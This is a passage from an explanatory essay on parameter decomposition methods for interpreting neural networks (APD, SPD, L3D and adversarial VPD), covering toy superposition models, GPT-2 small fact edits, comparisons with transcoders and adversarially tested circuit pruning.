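- At k = 1, fewer functions were spread out, but more components carried out two functions completely. In batches with more active features than places, doubling up is the only way to cover them all.

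When Braun and colleagues limited each component to rank one in each layer, doubling up became impossible and almost all the spreading at k = 1.28 disappeared.

A version with 25 neurons in each of two layers gave similar results with more doubling. APD also had trouble with a handwritten network that computes four functions, which should have been an easy case because each function has its own neurons. Small changes in the settings produced very different decompositions, and even the best-looking run left some weights in the wrong component. The APD paper suggests that the difficulty may have come from using a handwritten network instead of a trained one.

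### Replacing scores with random ablation

SPD requires every subcomponent to have rank one. The compressed-computation model has 100,000 weights to decompose, so APD's 130 full-sized components represent 13 million numbers. A rank-one subcomponent of one of the model's two matrices needs only 1,050 numbers, 1,000 for one direction and 50 for the other. With 100 subcomponents per matrix, SPD needs 210,000 numbers in total.

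Each training step then works as follows:

1. For each subcomponent, SPD measures how strongly the incoming activations align with the direction it reads from. This gives a single number.
2. A very small neural network, typically with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, converts that number into a causal importance g.
3. SPD draws the subcomponent's mask at random between g and 1.
4. It runs the network with the masked weights and compares the output with the original.
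5. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictors together.

The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{all masked}}+\beta_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{one masked}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

The second term is the output error when the masks apply to all the matrices at once. Using so many random masks makes this error noisy, so the third term averages the errors from masking one matrix at a time. The last term is the penalty on importance.

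For one subcomponent that contributes an amount c to the output, the squared error with mask m is c²(1 − m)², which averages c²(1 − g)²/3 over random masks. The total loss balances this error against the penalty. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0, β₃ = 0.003 and p = 1, it is lowest at g ≈ 0.996 when c is 1, and at g = 0 when c is below about 0.07. The penalty therefore determines how large a subcomponent's effect must be for it to count as used.

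It also explains why SPD avoids shrinkage. An importance of 0.996 lets the mask fall slightly below 1, but the weights keep their full size. APD penalised the weights directly, so its simplicity loss conflicted with faithfulness.

Bushnaq and colleagues give three further reasons for SPD's greater stability. SPD has no k to choose, and it is much less sensitive to β₃ than APD is to k. Even a subcomponent with an importance of zero is nearly always partly on, so its weights still receive a gradient and training can correct them, while APD adjusts only the components it selects. Finally, SPD measures the effects of removals directly instead of estimating them from gradients.

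### SPD on the same models

SPD recovered the columns of the superposition models almost perfectly. In the table, a direction score of 1 means every column has a component that points in the same direction as that column, and a length score of 1 means their lengths match too.

| Model | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
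| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

A decomposition can get perfect scores without separating anything. The scores compare each column with the corresponding column of the best-matching component, so a single component equal to the whole undecomposed matrix would score 1 on both. For APD, the separation is visible only in plots of the components. For SPD, the direction score is stronger evidence of separation, because all the columns of a rank-one subcomponent lie along the same line, so matching five columns that point in five directions takes five subcomponents.

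The last two models have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes its input through unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues added it to test for feature splitting, the tendency of methods such as transcoders to find ever narrower parts when more are allowed. With 20 subcomponents allowed, SPD used two for the two-dimensional identity, the fewest that can sum to it, and five for the columns. APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

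In the run on the compressed-computation model, SPD had 100 subcomponents available for the matrix leading into the neurons and 100 for the matrix leading out. It used all 100 in the first matrix, one per function, though the count itself isn't surprising given the limit. In the second it used only 50, most of which were active for any input. Bushnaq and colleagues treat those 50 as a single component of rank 50.

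SPD gave similar results with the neurons spread over two or three layers, whereas APD had worked poorly on models with more than two layers. But the results for these deeper models varied with the random seed. The two-layer decomposition also gave neurons slightly too much weight, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

### Does the sum requirement leave anything to find?

In an online discussion of SPD, one reader objected that the method does nothing useful because its parts must sum to the original weights. The reader argued that if a matrix handles more features than it has dimensions, the parts should sum to more than the matrix, since the same weights serve several computations at once. Requiring an exact sum would limit SPD to either an ordinary basis or the whole matrix as one block.

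In the example of the two-dimensional identity, five features point to the corners of a pentagon. Five rank-one pieces could each pass one feature through at full strength, but together they would add up to 2.5 times the identity. To sum to the identity, each piece has to shrink to 0.4 of its strength, so a feature's own piece supplies only 40% of its signal and the other four supply the rest. All five pieces are then needed on every input, while SPD's solution needs only two.

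One of SPD's authors replied that this is the correct answer, because the matrix does the same thing to every input. SPD would usually find many parts in a matrix followed by nonlinear units that are sometimes off. The author also denied that superposition makes the parts sum to more than the whole. Activations can carry more features than they have dimensions, but in the known theoretical constructions the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights. For example, a weight of 3 can be the sum of 2 from one circuit and 1 from another.

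The reply is convincing about what the sum requirement means. A layer that only copies its input has no separate mechanism for each feature, even though someone tracing features through the network might want a separate account of each. But the toy results don't refute the reader's belief that SPD can never find more parts in a matrix than the larger of its two dimensions, because none of the examples exceeds that number. The author agreed that the paper has no such example and mentioned only a very preliminary one from a tiny language model.

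They also discussed a harder case, in which a layer recognises more two-word phrases than there are dimensions in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The author expected SPD to split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part for each phrase. That would be a much better test of superposition than the identity, because each phrase triggers its own computation.

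### Is compressed computation a good test?

APD split the outgoing matrix of the compressed-computation model into roughly one part per function, while SPD treated it as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure which was right before they ran SPD, and they now attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen k. Part of their evidence is that SPD's decomposition looks cleaner, so the known answer meant for testing SPD is based partly on SPD's own output.

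An independent argument also supports the single block. The outgoing matrix receives activations from 50 neurons, and 100 functions can't all have separate directions in 50 dimensions. A part meant for one function would therefore also respond to others, and no later nonlinearity removes the resulting noise.

The incoming matrix is a weak test for a different reason. The model represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so each input has a reading direction that responds to it and not to the other 99. As the same reader pointed out, the matrix can therefore be split into one rank-one part per input, whatever the network has learned to do with its neurons. SPD's success shows only that it can find this split.

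A 2025 post by Jai Bhagat and colleagues goes further. Its title, *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*, gives their conclusion, and they attribute the model's behaviour to noise from its random embedding. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs before the neurons do anything. If wᵢ is the direction for input i, the neurons reduce the error at output i to zero by supplying

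$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j.$$

The second part is a sizable correction for noise. When one input is active at strength x, the leakage adds about 0.1x² of squared error across the other 99 outputs. The 50 functions missing from the obvious solution add 0.25x² on average. A network can therefore do better than that solution by cancelling noise, without computing more functions than it has neurons.

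The SPD author in the discussion agreed that this makes the model a poorer test than the team had hoped. Braun and colleagues had coined the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that the model depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. The experiments still show that both methods can find which neurons the network uses for each input, but not that either can separate nonlinear computations in superposition. Testing that was the main reason for building the model.

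### Why SPD seemed to split features

Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the importance penalty β₃ on this model. When the penalty was too low, several incoming subcomponents counted as used for each input. When it was too high, the outgoing block broke into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per function, each with small importance values for other functions as well. This looks like the feature splitting that parameter decomposition is supposed to prevent. The high penalty also increased the output errors and pushed the largest importance values well below 1.

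The form of the penalty, which used p = 2, may be part of the explanation. Fifty subcomponents with an importance of 1 give a penalty of 50 on each input, but one with an importance of 0.7 and ninety-nine with 0.1 give a penalty of only about 1.5. With a large enough β₃, that reduction can outweigh a substantial error.

Another likely cause is that the 2025 method allowed negative masks. An importance function that is flat below zero gives no gradient there, so the researchers gave it a slight slope, which let importances go negative. They reasoned that a part with no effect on the output should be just as harmless when slightly reversed. But the penalty counted every negative importance as zero.

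The average mask on a part is (1 + g)/2, which is always 0.5 for an ordinary unused part (g = 0). If the predictor can output g = −0.5 on some inputs, the average falls to 0.25 on those inputs while the penalty stays at zero. Supposedly unused parts can then adjust the output differently for each input, which would help repair the errors caused by a bad split. Spurious splitting mostly stopped once the team ruled out negative masks, so the splitting in this experiment was probably at least partly an artefact of allowing them, rather than a basic failure of parameter decomposition.

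### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith first tried SPD on a small two-layer transformer whose correct mechanism is clear. The model receives a sequence in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and must output the token that followed its first appearance. To do so, it must first mark the token that followed the special one and then copy it to the end. SPD found this two-step circuit. Five of the six attention matrices needed one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11.

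The final output matched closely, but the first layer's attention pattern did not (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). This mismatch may be harmless because the loss covered only the last token. Positions that don't affect the answer could therefore lose all their subcomponents, and an attention head without subcomponents spreads its attention evenly.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, SPD often added new mechanisms to weights that weren't needed for the two sentences, typically in the last layer, where a few subcomponents can directly produce the word "golf". This is a mild version of the lookup table described earlier, and it appeared even though training included both the faithfulness loss and random masks.

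Christensen and Smith addressed this by replacing a random selection of layers at each step and leaving the rest of the model intact. A shortcut in the last layer is then sometimes missing when other layers depend on it, and it may interfere with the original layers when they are functioning normally. They weighted the losses from these partial replacements 100 times as heavily as the losses from replacing every layer.

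The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across both sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were active only for parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". The researchers edited the original model by removing everything its weights did along these subcomponents' reading and writing directions. This lowered the probability of the matching sport and had little effect on the other sentence. They also tested the edit on 100 other facts, and the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

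The edits show that these directions matter, but not that they store the facts. Earlier research had found that editing a layer can change a fact even if that layer doesn't store it. Christensen and Smith show this too. When they deleted the whole layer where editing the basketball fact worked best, the model still answered correctly. They can't run the same check on the first MLP layer because the model stops working without it.

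They also give no faithfulness or reconstruction losses for GPT-2 small, so the size of the remaining error is unknown. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and did not compare the decomposition with a known mechanism. SPD needed only 96 subcomponents for two sentences after training on those same sentences, so this figure is very weak evidence of how many GPT-2 small uses for ordinary text.

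### Finding directions without ablation

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, introduced L3D, a method for finding mechanisms without removing any part of the network. L3D measures the difference between the network's output for one input and its output for another, chosen at random, then computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It trains a set of directions in weight space so that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any such pair of inputs.

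The directions don't have to sum to the original weights, and Chrisman and colleagues don't claim that the network still works without the inactive directions. They measure success by the part of the gradient that the selected directions fail to reconstruct, relative to the size of the whole gradient. In the model with five features in two dimensions, this error was 19%, although the five directions lined up almost perfectly with the features. The researchers attribute the error to interference when several features are active together.

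They also tested the directions by moving the weights a short distance along each one. Moving along the direction for one feature mainly changed the outputs for inputs containing that feature, with small effects on features that interfere with it. The test avoids having to choose a replacement for a removed part, but it measures only the network's sensitivity near its current weights, so it would miss the redundant pair described earlier. In the superposition model, moving far enough along a direction could switch off a feature's computation completely, but they warn that this is harder in networks whose outputs depend on their weights in more complicated ways.

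## Training against the worst ablation

When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy networks to language models, they found that random masks can miss serious errors. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary to their 2025 stochastic method. The adversary is an optimiser that searches the permitted masks for ones that damage the output.

### The five losses

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to lower a weighted sum of five losses:

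| Loss | Weight | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence under adversarial masks | 0.5 | Unused parts are safe to remove in the worst combinations found |
| KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 | Unused parts are safe to remove in typical combinations |
| Importance penalty, the sum of gᵖ | 0.0002 | Few parts count as used |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | No part counts as used too often |
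| Mean squared size of the leftover | 10,000,000 | The subcomponents sum to the original weights |

The random masks still help, mainly by keeping training from stalling early on. They also keep it from improving the worst case while making the average case worse.

For both kinds of mask, each training step picks a random number from 1 to 24, masks that many of the model's 24 weight matrices, chosen at random, and leaves the others intact. Masking random subsets replaces the two separate losses of the 2025 method and takes one forward pass instead of one for each matrix.

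Bushnaq and colleagues call the leftover part of each matrix the *delta component*:

$$\Delta = W-\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Here V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads from and U_c is the direction it writes to. The leftover can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation that the subcomponents don't explain. The fifth loss keeps the leftover small because the masks don't fully prevent this in practice, although they should in theory, since the leftover always counts as unused. Training starts with 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the weights. By the end of training, the typical leftover was about 0.0015 per weight.

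### How the adversary finds a bad mask

The adversary controls r in the earlier mask formula, m = g + (1 − g)r, so it can lower a part's mask only as far as the part's causal importance g. It uses *projected gradient ascent*, which computes how the output error changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the error, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1.

The cancelling pair from earlier has the squared error 25(a − b)², where a and b are the masks on two parts labelled unused. Suppose the search starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 and multiplies each gradient by 0.02:

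| Step | a | b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 1 (cut from 1.9) | 0 (cut from −0.8) | 25 |

Three steps are enough to find the worst mask. The same search exposes the sliced version of the sign trick, which random masks almost never do. R's slices all have the same gradient and B's all have the opposite one, so the search moves each group together.

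A gradient search can also fail to find the worst ablation. If a and b start exactly equal, both gradients are zero and the search never moves. The error an adversary finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst error, and a low value may just mean that the search was weak.

### One adversary for training, another for evaluation

A full search at every training step would take too much computation, so the training adversary is *persistent*, meaning that it keeps its values of r from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. Each batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, which makes 32,768 token slots. Each slot has its own r for every subcomponent, or about 1.3 billion values in total. At the adversary's learning rate of 0.01, an r takes roughly 33 training steps to move from 0 to 1, and its slot holds a different text at each step. The adversary therefore tends to accumulate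 changes that do damage on one text after another.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this shortcut efficient but unprincipled. Training the decomposition against the adversary could trap the adversary at a local maximum, where it no longer finds harmful ablations. A low adversarial loss would then be weak evidence that the decomposition is faithful.

For evaluation, they start a fresh search on each batch, run it for more steps, and keep r the same for a given subcomponent across every text in the batch. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.57 against the persistent adversary and 0.93 against a fresh one. Part of the gap may come from training on random subsets of the matrices, which limits the damage a mask can do. Under random masks, the KL divergence was 0.24 in both training and evaluation.

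### Decomposing a small language model

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that VPD decomposed. At the end of training, 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text, or fewer than nine per matrix, though most of the matrices could have a rank of up to 768. The last layer used 92 per position and the second layer only 19.

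The decomposition took a lot of computation for a small model. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the language model itself. But the importance network is much larger than the language model, and training it took about twice as much computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That estimate doesn't include the masked passes.

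Bushnaq and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss with the leftover removed and the subcomponents masked in several ways. They converted each loss into *pretraining compute recovered*, the percentage of training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Masks on the subcomponents | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
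| All fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Fully on if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Fully on if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance values | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Fully on if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

To explain an output, a researcher would study the parts labelled as used. With only those parts on, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Ignoring importances below 0.1 barely changes this result, so the weakest used parts contribute little.

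A more common way to report such results is the share of the loss recovered relative to a model with parts set to zero. According to a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, this gives misleadingly large numbers. For example, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a cross-entropy of about 10.8. Relative to that baseline, a loss of 2.94 recovers 97% of the model's performance, though only 12% of the compute.

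Pretraining compute recovered can also be a distorted measure. The model trained on nearly 800 tokens per weight, so its loss was probably falling very slowly by the end, and a tiny increase in loss can correspond to a large share of the compute. Just leaving out the leftover raises the loss by 0.01, which is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10% recovered, for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. VPD's 8% to 27% covers all the layers at once, but comparing such different models assumes that they used their training compute with similar efficiency.

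The losses in VPD compare only final outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues left out a loss on the activations inside the network, some of which are just interference from superposition. When they added one, the mean squared error on the activations fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. So even without that loss, VPD comes fairly close to matching the activations as well as it can, though it could still reproduce an output through the wrong intermediate values.

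### How the decomposition holds up under attack

The next results come from a fresh adversary searching on a batch of 128 texts, with one shared r per subcomponent:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps of the search, the model can still produce text that isn't complete nonsense. A uniform guess over all tokens would have a KL divergence of about 8.1, assuming the original model is about as confident as it is accurate. Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, the search finds masks that are much worse than a uniform guess, because the model becomes confident in the wrong tokens. These masks change only the leftover and parts with an importance below 1, and nearly all of those parts are unused according to the decomposition.

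The adversary was added because some masks make the output worse than random. Such masks still exist after adversarial training. The adversary seems to have made them harder to find, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

The most direct evidence that the adversary helps comes from a control run with the same settings but no adversarial loss. Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy of both decompositions at different values of r. Training with the adversary greatly improved cross-entropy, especially when r was small and the unused parts were therefore mostly switched off. The graph doesn't show the KL divergence under attack, so we can't tell from it how many more steps of search the decomposition can withstand.

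Random masks almost never turn off nearly all the unused parts at once, so a method trained only on them can fail in that case, which even the joint ablation test covers. Suppose 100 parts back each other up, and the output is min(1, S/30), where S is the sum of their masks. With every part on, S is 100 and the output is 1. Under independent random masks, S is nearly always between 40 and 60, so the output is still 1. The method could therefore label all 100 parts as unused, although removing them together reduces the output to 0. An adversary that lowers all the masks together would find this failure.

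### Why full robustness is too much to ask

A decomposition that held up against every permitted mask would satisfy the any-combination test exactly, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring this would rule out some good decompositions. In theoretical models of circuits in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. The noise is harmless because its sign varies between circuits, so it mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary can prevent this cancellation by removing every circuit whose noise is negative and keeping the rest.

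Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, and each adds either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. If every circuit has an independent random mask, the typical shift in the output is

$$0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000/3}\approx 0.06.$$

The worst mask removes the roughly 5,000 negative contributions and shifts the output by about 5, nearly 90 times the typical shift. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of idle circuits, so the problem gets worse in larger models. To keep the worst shift below 0.1, the decomposition could label only about 200 of the 10,000 circuits as unused. The explanation would have to include the other 9,800, even though the network hardly uses them.

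This is why the evaluation adversary has to share its mask across a batch. The noise has different signs on different inputs, so a mask tuned to one input has little effect on another. If the signs are independent, a mask that pushes 128 inputs in the same direction can shift each of them by only about 0.35, compared with 5 for a mask tuned to one input. Sharing the mask does not reduce systematic errors. If two parts contribute 5 and −5 on every input, removing just one of them shifts every output by 5.

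A drawback of sharing is that errors on rare inputs barely change the average. A batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each has 65,536 positions, so a mechanism that acts on one token in 10,000 appears at six or seven of them. Even a KL divergence of 10 at those positions would add only 0.001 to the average.

Noise probably can't explain the worst results in the table of attacks, since those masks were shared across 128 texts. A KL divergence of 40 with shared masks suggests that the decomposition also has systematic errors. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is possible. They also call their own search relatively primitive, and a better one could find even worse masks for the same decomposition.

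### Is there a usable pass mark?

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting from how the decomposition will be used, meaning which parts users might realistically remove and on which data users care about the result. Masks that cause trouble may not matter if they are very unlikely to come up in that work.

Their example is deleting a model's knowledge of biology. Someone removes subcomponents that are important only in biology texts and expects the model to behave normally on everything else. The mask that removes them would almost certainly not be tuned to the noise on some unrelated sentence, and if it were, the model would misbehave on that sentence and few others. They accept that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful, but they think a much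 shorter explanation is usually worth that loss of faithfulness.

This works well as a standard for a particular edit. A researcher can choose the parts to remove, the texts on which the model's output should stay the same, and the largest acceptable KL divergence, and then measure the result. It doesn't provide a general pass mark for a decomposition, because it doesn't determine whether 0.83 after 20 steps is good enough or whether 20 is the right number of steps.

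The standard also assumes that people don't search for ablations that change the output in unusual ways. But some of the main uses of a decomposition involve optimisation, such as pruning it to a small circuit for a single prompt. Like the adversary, an optimiser can find unusual masks that a person would never pick by hand, so the rarity of a mask is much less reassuring.

Finding a harmful mask on one batch and applying it to a new one would also help separate noise from systematic errors. Most of the damage should disappear on the new batch if it came from fitting the mask to the first, but it should remain if it came from a real defect. The KL values in the table were measured on the same batch used for the search, so they can't separate these two causes.

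### When one piece holds two mechanisms

Passing the adversarial test doesn't guarantee that each subcomponent does only one thing. If two mechanisms read from different directions but write to the same one, their sum still has rank one:

$$U V_A^{\top}+U V_B^{\top}=U\,(V_A+V_B)^{\top}$$

Suppose the model needs mechanism A at 500 positions in a batch and mechanism B at 500 others. The importance penalty is the same whether A and B are separate subcomponents or merged into one, because both cases count as 1,000 uses. If the model needed both mechanisms at any position, merging them would lower the penalty.

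Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of this in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations aligned with the reading direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way. A more extreme theoretical construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time, and eight rank-one pieces can hold all 64.

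The frequency penalty makes merging more expensive. If a subcomponent is fully used N times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

$$N\log_2(1+N).$$

For the merged subcomponent, this is 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970. For the two separate ones, it is 2 × 500 × log₂ 501, or about 8,970, so the split now has the lower penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a small error in a subcomponent's weights does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones have to be stored more precisely, with more bits. But they say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

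The incentive to split two mechanisms disappears when they often act together. With the penalty weights used in the 2026 run, two mechanisms that each act 500 times incur a lower penalty when kept separate only if they coincide in less than about 15% of their uses. Two mechanisms that act independently, each at half of all positions, would coincide in half of their uses, so the penalties would favour leaving them merged if one rank-one piece could hold both.

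Separating two mechanisms is easier when they can't fit into one rank-one piece. The decomposition then needs two subcomponents anyway, and the penalties favour splitting the mechanisms so that each subcomponent is used as rarely as possible. A reply under the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues concedes that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position. Its writer maintains that somewhat less frequent circuits should be separable in theory, unless they are always active at the same time, but is unsure whether training would separate them in practice. VPD can at least find a mechanism that acts almost everywhere. It assigned the model's attention to the previous token mainly to one pair of subcomponents, which counted as used at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions.

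The results don't clearly show whether the frequency penalty solved the original problem. One subcomponent in the final decomposition has the automatic label "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". It could be a single mechanism that compares the two classes of words, or a part shared by two mechanisms. The importance values can't distinguish these cases because they don't depend on the sign of the activation.

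### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to VPD for breaking a model's MLP layers into small parts. A *per-layer* transcoder approximates one MLP layer. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds on the same language model and replaced all four of its MLP layers with transcoders at once.

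With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the cross-entropy less than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active parts. This held whether the count was per weight matrix, per MLP layer, or of the total weights in the active parts. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is arguably unfair, since VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match the activations at each layer.

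The researchers also compared how easy VPD's subcomponents and ordinary transcoder features are to interpret. They gave a language model a set of texts that activated a given subcomponent or feature, plus one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as well as the features, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

For a fairer test of accuracy, Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders on the final output. This raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input when several layers are replaced. It can receive the activations of the original model, or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. They trained separate versions for each case, and another in which only one layer is replaced at a time. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and VPD, where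 they report it:

| Method | Inputs with earlier errors | Original inputs | One layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they run under the same conditions they were trained under. But the transcoders get several times worse when those conditions change, and cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

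Suppose, for example, that the first of two layers should pass on x unchanged and the second should double it. The first transcoder outputs only 0.8x, and the second learns to multiply its input by 2.5 to compensate, so together they give the correct output, 2x. If the second transcoder receives the original x, however, it outputs 2.5x. Neither transcoder matches its own layer, and their errors cancel only when the two are used together. Similarly, two parts can pass the joint ablation test because they cancel each other.

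VPD's stability is good evidence that its parts don't depend on each other's errors in this way. One reason for the stability is that every set of masked weights still runs through the original model's architecture. But VPD is also trained on random subsets of the weight matrices, so its training covers conditions much like all three in the table, whereas each transcoder was trained under only one. Training transcoders on a random mixture of the three would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the variety of training conditions.

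The VPD figures in this table are also higher than expected. In the earlier results, keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the cross-entropy by 0.23 when the rule was applied to all 24 matrices, but here the same rule raises it by at least 0.32 when applied to the MLP layers alone. The two sets of measurements probably used different set-ups, so comparing methods within each table is safer than comparing them across tables.

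Independent work also gives reasons to distrust transcoders even when they match a model's output well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that common sparsity penalties can encourage the one-step shortcuts described earlier. It also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

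## Testing a pruned circuit beyond its task score

The decomposed language model uses hundreds of subcomponents on even a short prompt, which is too many to study at once. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune the decomposition further by freezing the subcomponents and learning new importance values for one prompt. This is much like learning a mask over neurons or edges. They do it with and without an adversary, so their results also show how ordinary mask learning performs under a stricter test.

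### Six parts or 150

The prompt is "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find a circuit, the optimiser minimises the cross-entropy on "her" at that position plus a penalty on the importance values. The version without an adversary uses the importance values as the masks. In the adversarial version, half of the loss comes from random masks and half from masks the adversary picks in four steps of gradient ascent. The table shows the probability of "her" for each circuit under three kinds of mask.

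| Circuit | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned without an adversary, 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Pruned with random masks only, 14 parts | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Pruned with an adversary, 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit has an excellent task score and is easy to understand. Four of its parts, in the first MLP layer and the last attention layer, carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". They matter in the full model too, where removing just one of them, in the last attention layer, changes the top prediction to "his".

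The claim that the model needs nothing outside the circuit fails. Four steps of search over the masks on the other parts push "her" below 0.0005. Random masks don't reveal this failure and even raise the score. They also work poorly for finding the circuit, since the 14 parts that survive pruning with random masks fail under the same search.

The settings explain some of the difference in size between the six-part and 150-part circuits, because the importance penalty was 11 times as heavy in the run that kept six. The adversary also attacks a single prompt, where it can exploit the harmless noise described in the last section. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 parts probably play some role, or the optimiser would have dropped them, but keeping some of them may only stop the adversary from attacking them. The circuit is probably also missing something, since 0.443 is still below 0.586.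 Six parts are far too few, but nobody knows the right number.

The prompt "The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Pruning with an adversary keeps 160 parts, and the resulting circuit gives "his" a probability of 0.383 under attack. Of the 150 parts in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in this circuit at the same positions. Pruning without an adversary again leaves six parts, which also fail under attack.

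Those six parts also give "his" on the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. Someone who had pruned only the prince prompt could easily have mistaken the six parts for a mechanism that chooses a pronoun by gender.

### Why a score above the full model's is a warning

The six-part circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, even though some of the parts it leaves out probably help the full model predict "her". A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose three groups of parts affect the log-odds of "her" after "lost". Evidence for "her" adds 3, pathways that favour other words subtract 6, and parts that suppress those pathways add 3.35.

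| Parts left on | Log-odds of "her" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups (the full model) | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Evidence for "her" only | 3 | 0.95 |
| A quarter of the evidence for "her" | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Evidence for "her" and the rivals | −3 | 0.05 |

If a mask deletes the pathways that lead to other predictions, the circuit no longer needs the parts that suppress them, so it becomes smaller and its score rises. It can then lose three-quarters of the real evidence for "her" and still score higher than the full model. But if an adversary turns those pathways back on, nothing suppresses them and the prediction fails. Bushnaq and colleagues give much the same explanation for their six parts, which can produce "her" but can't suppress the pathways that lead to other predictions.

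The loss encourages this because cross-entropy on the correct word keeps falling as the word's probability rises past 0.586, so the optimiser can lower the loss by deleting anything that favours another word. Even the 150-part circuit reaches 1.000 when its importance values are used as the masks. A loss that compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's would penalise scores that are too high as well as too low.

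Matching the full model's score doesn't prove faithfulness either. In the toy example, a mask could delete some of the evidence and some of the rivals and produce a score of 0.59 by coincidence.

### A necessary step that the score misses

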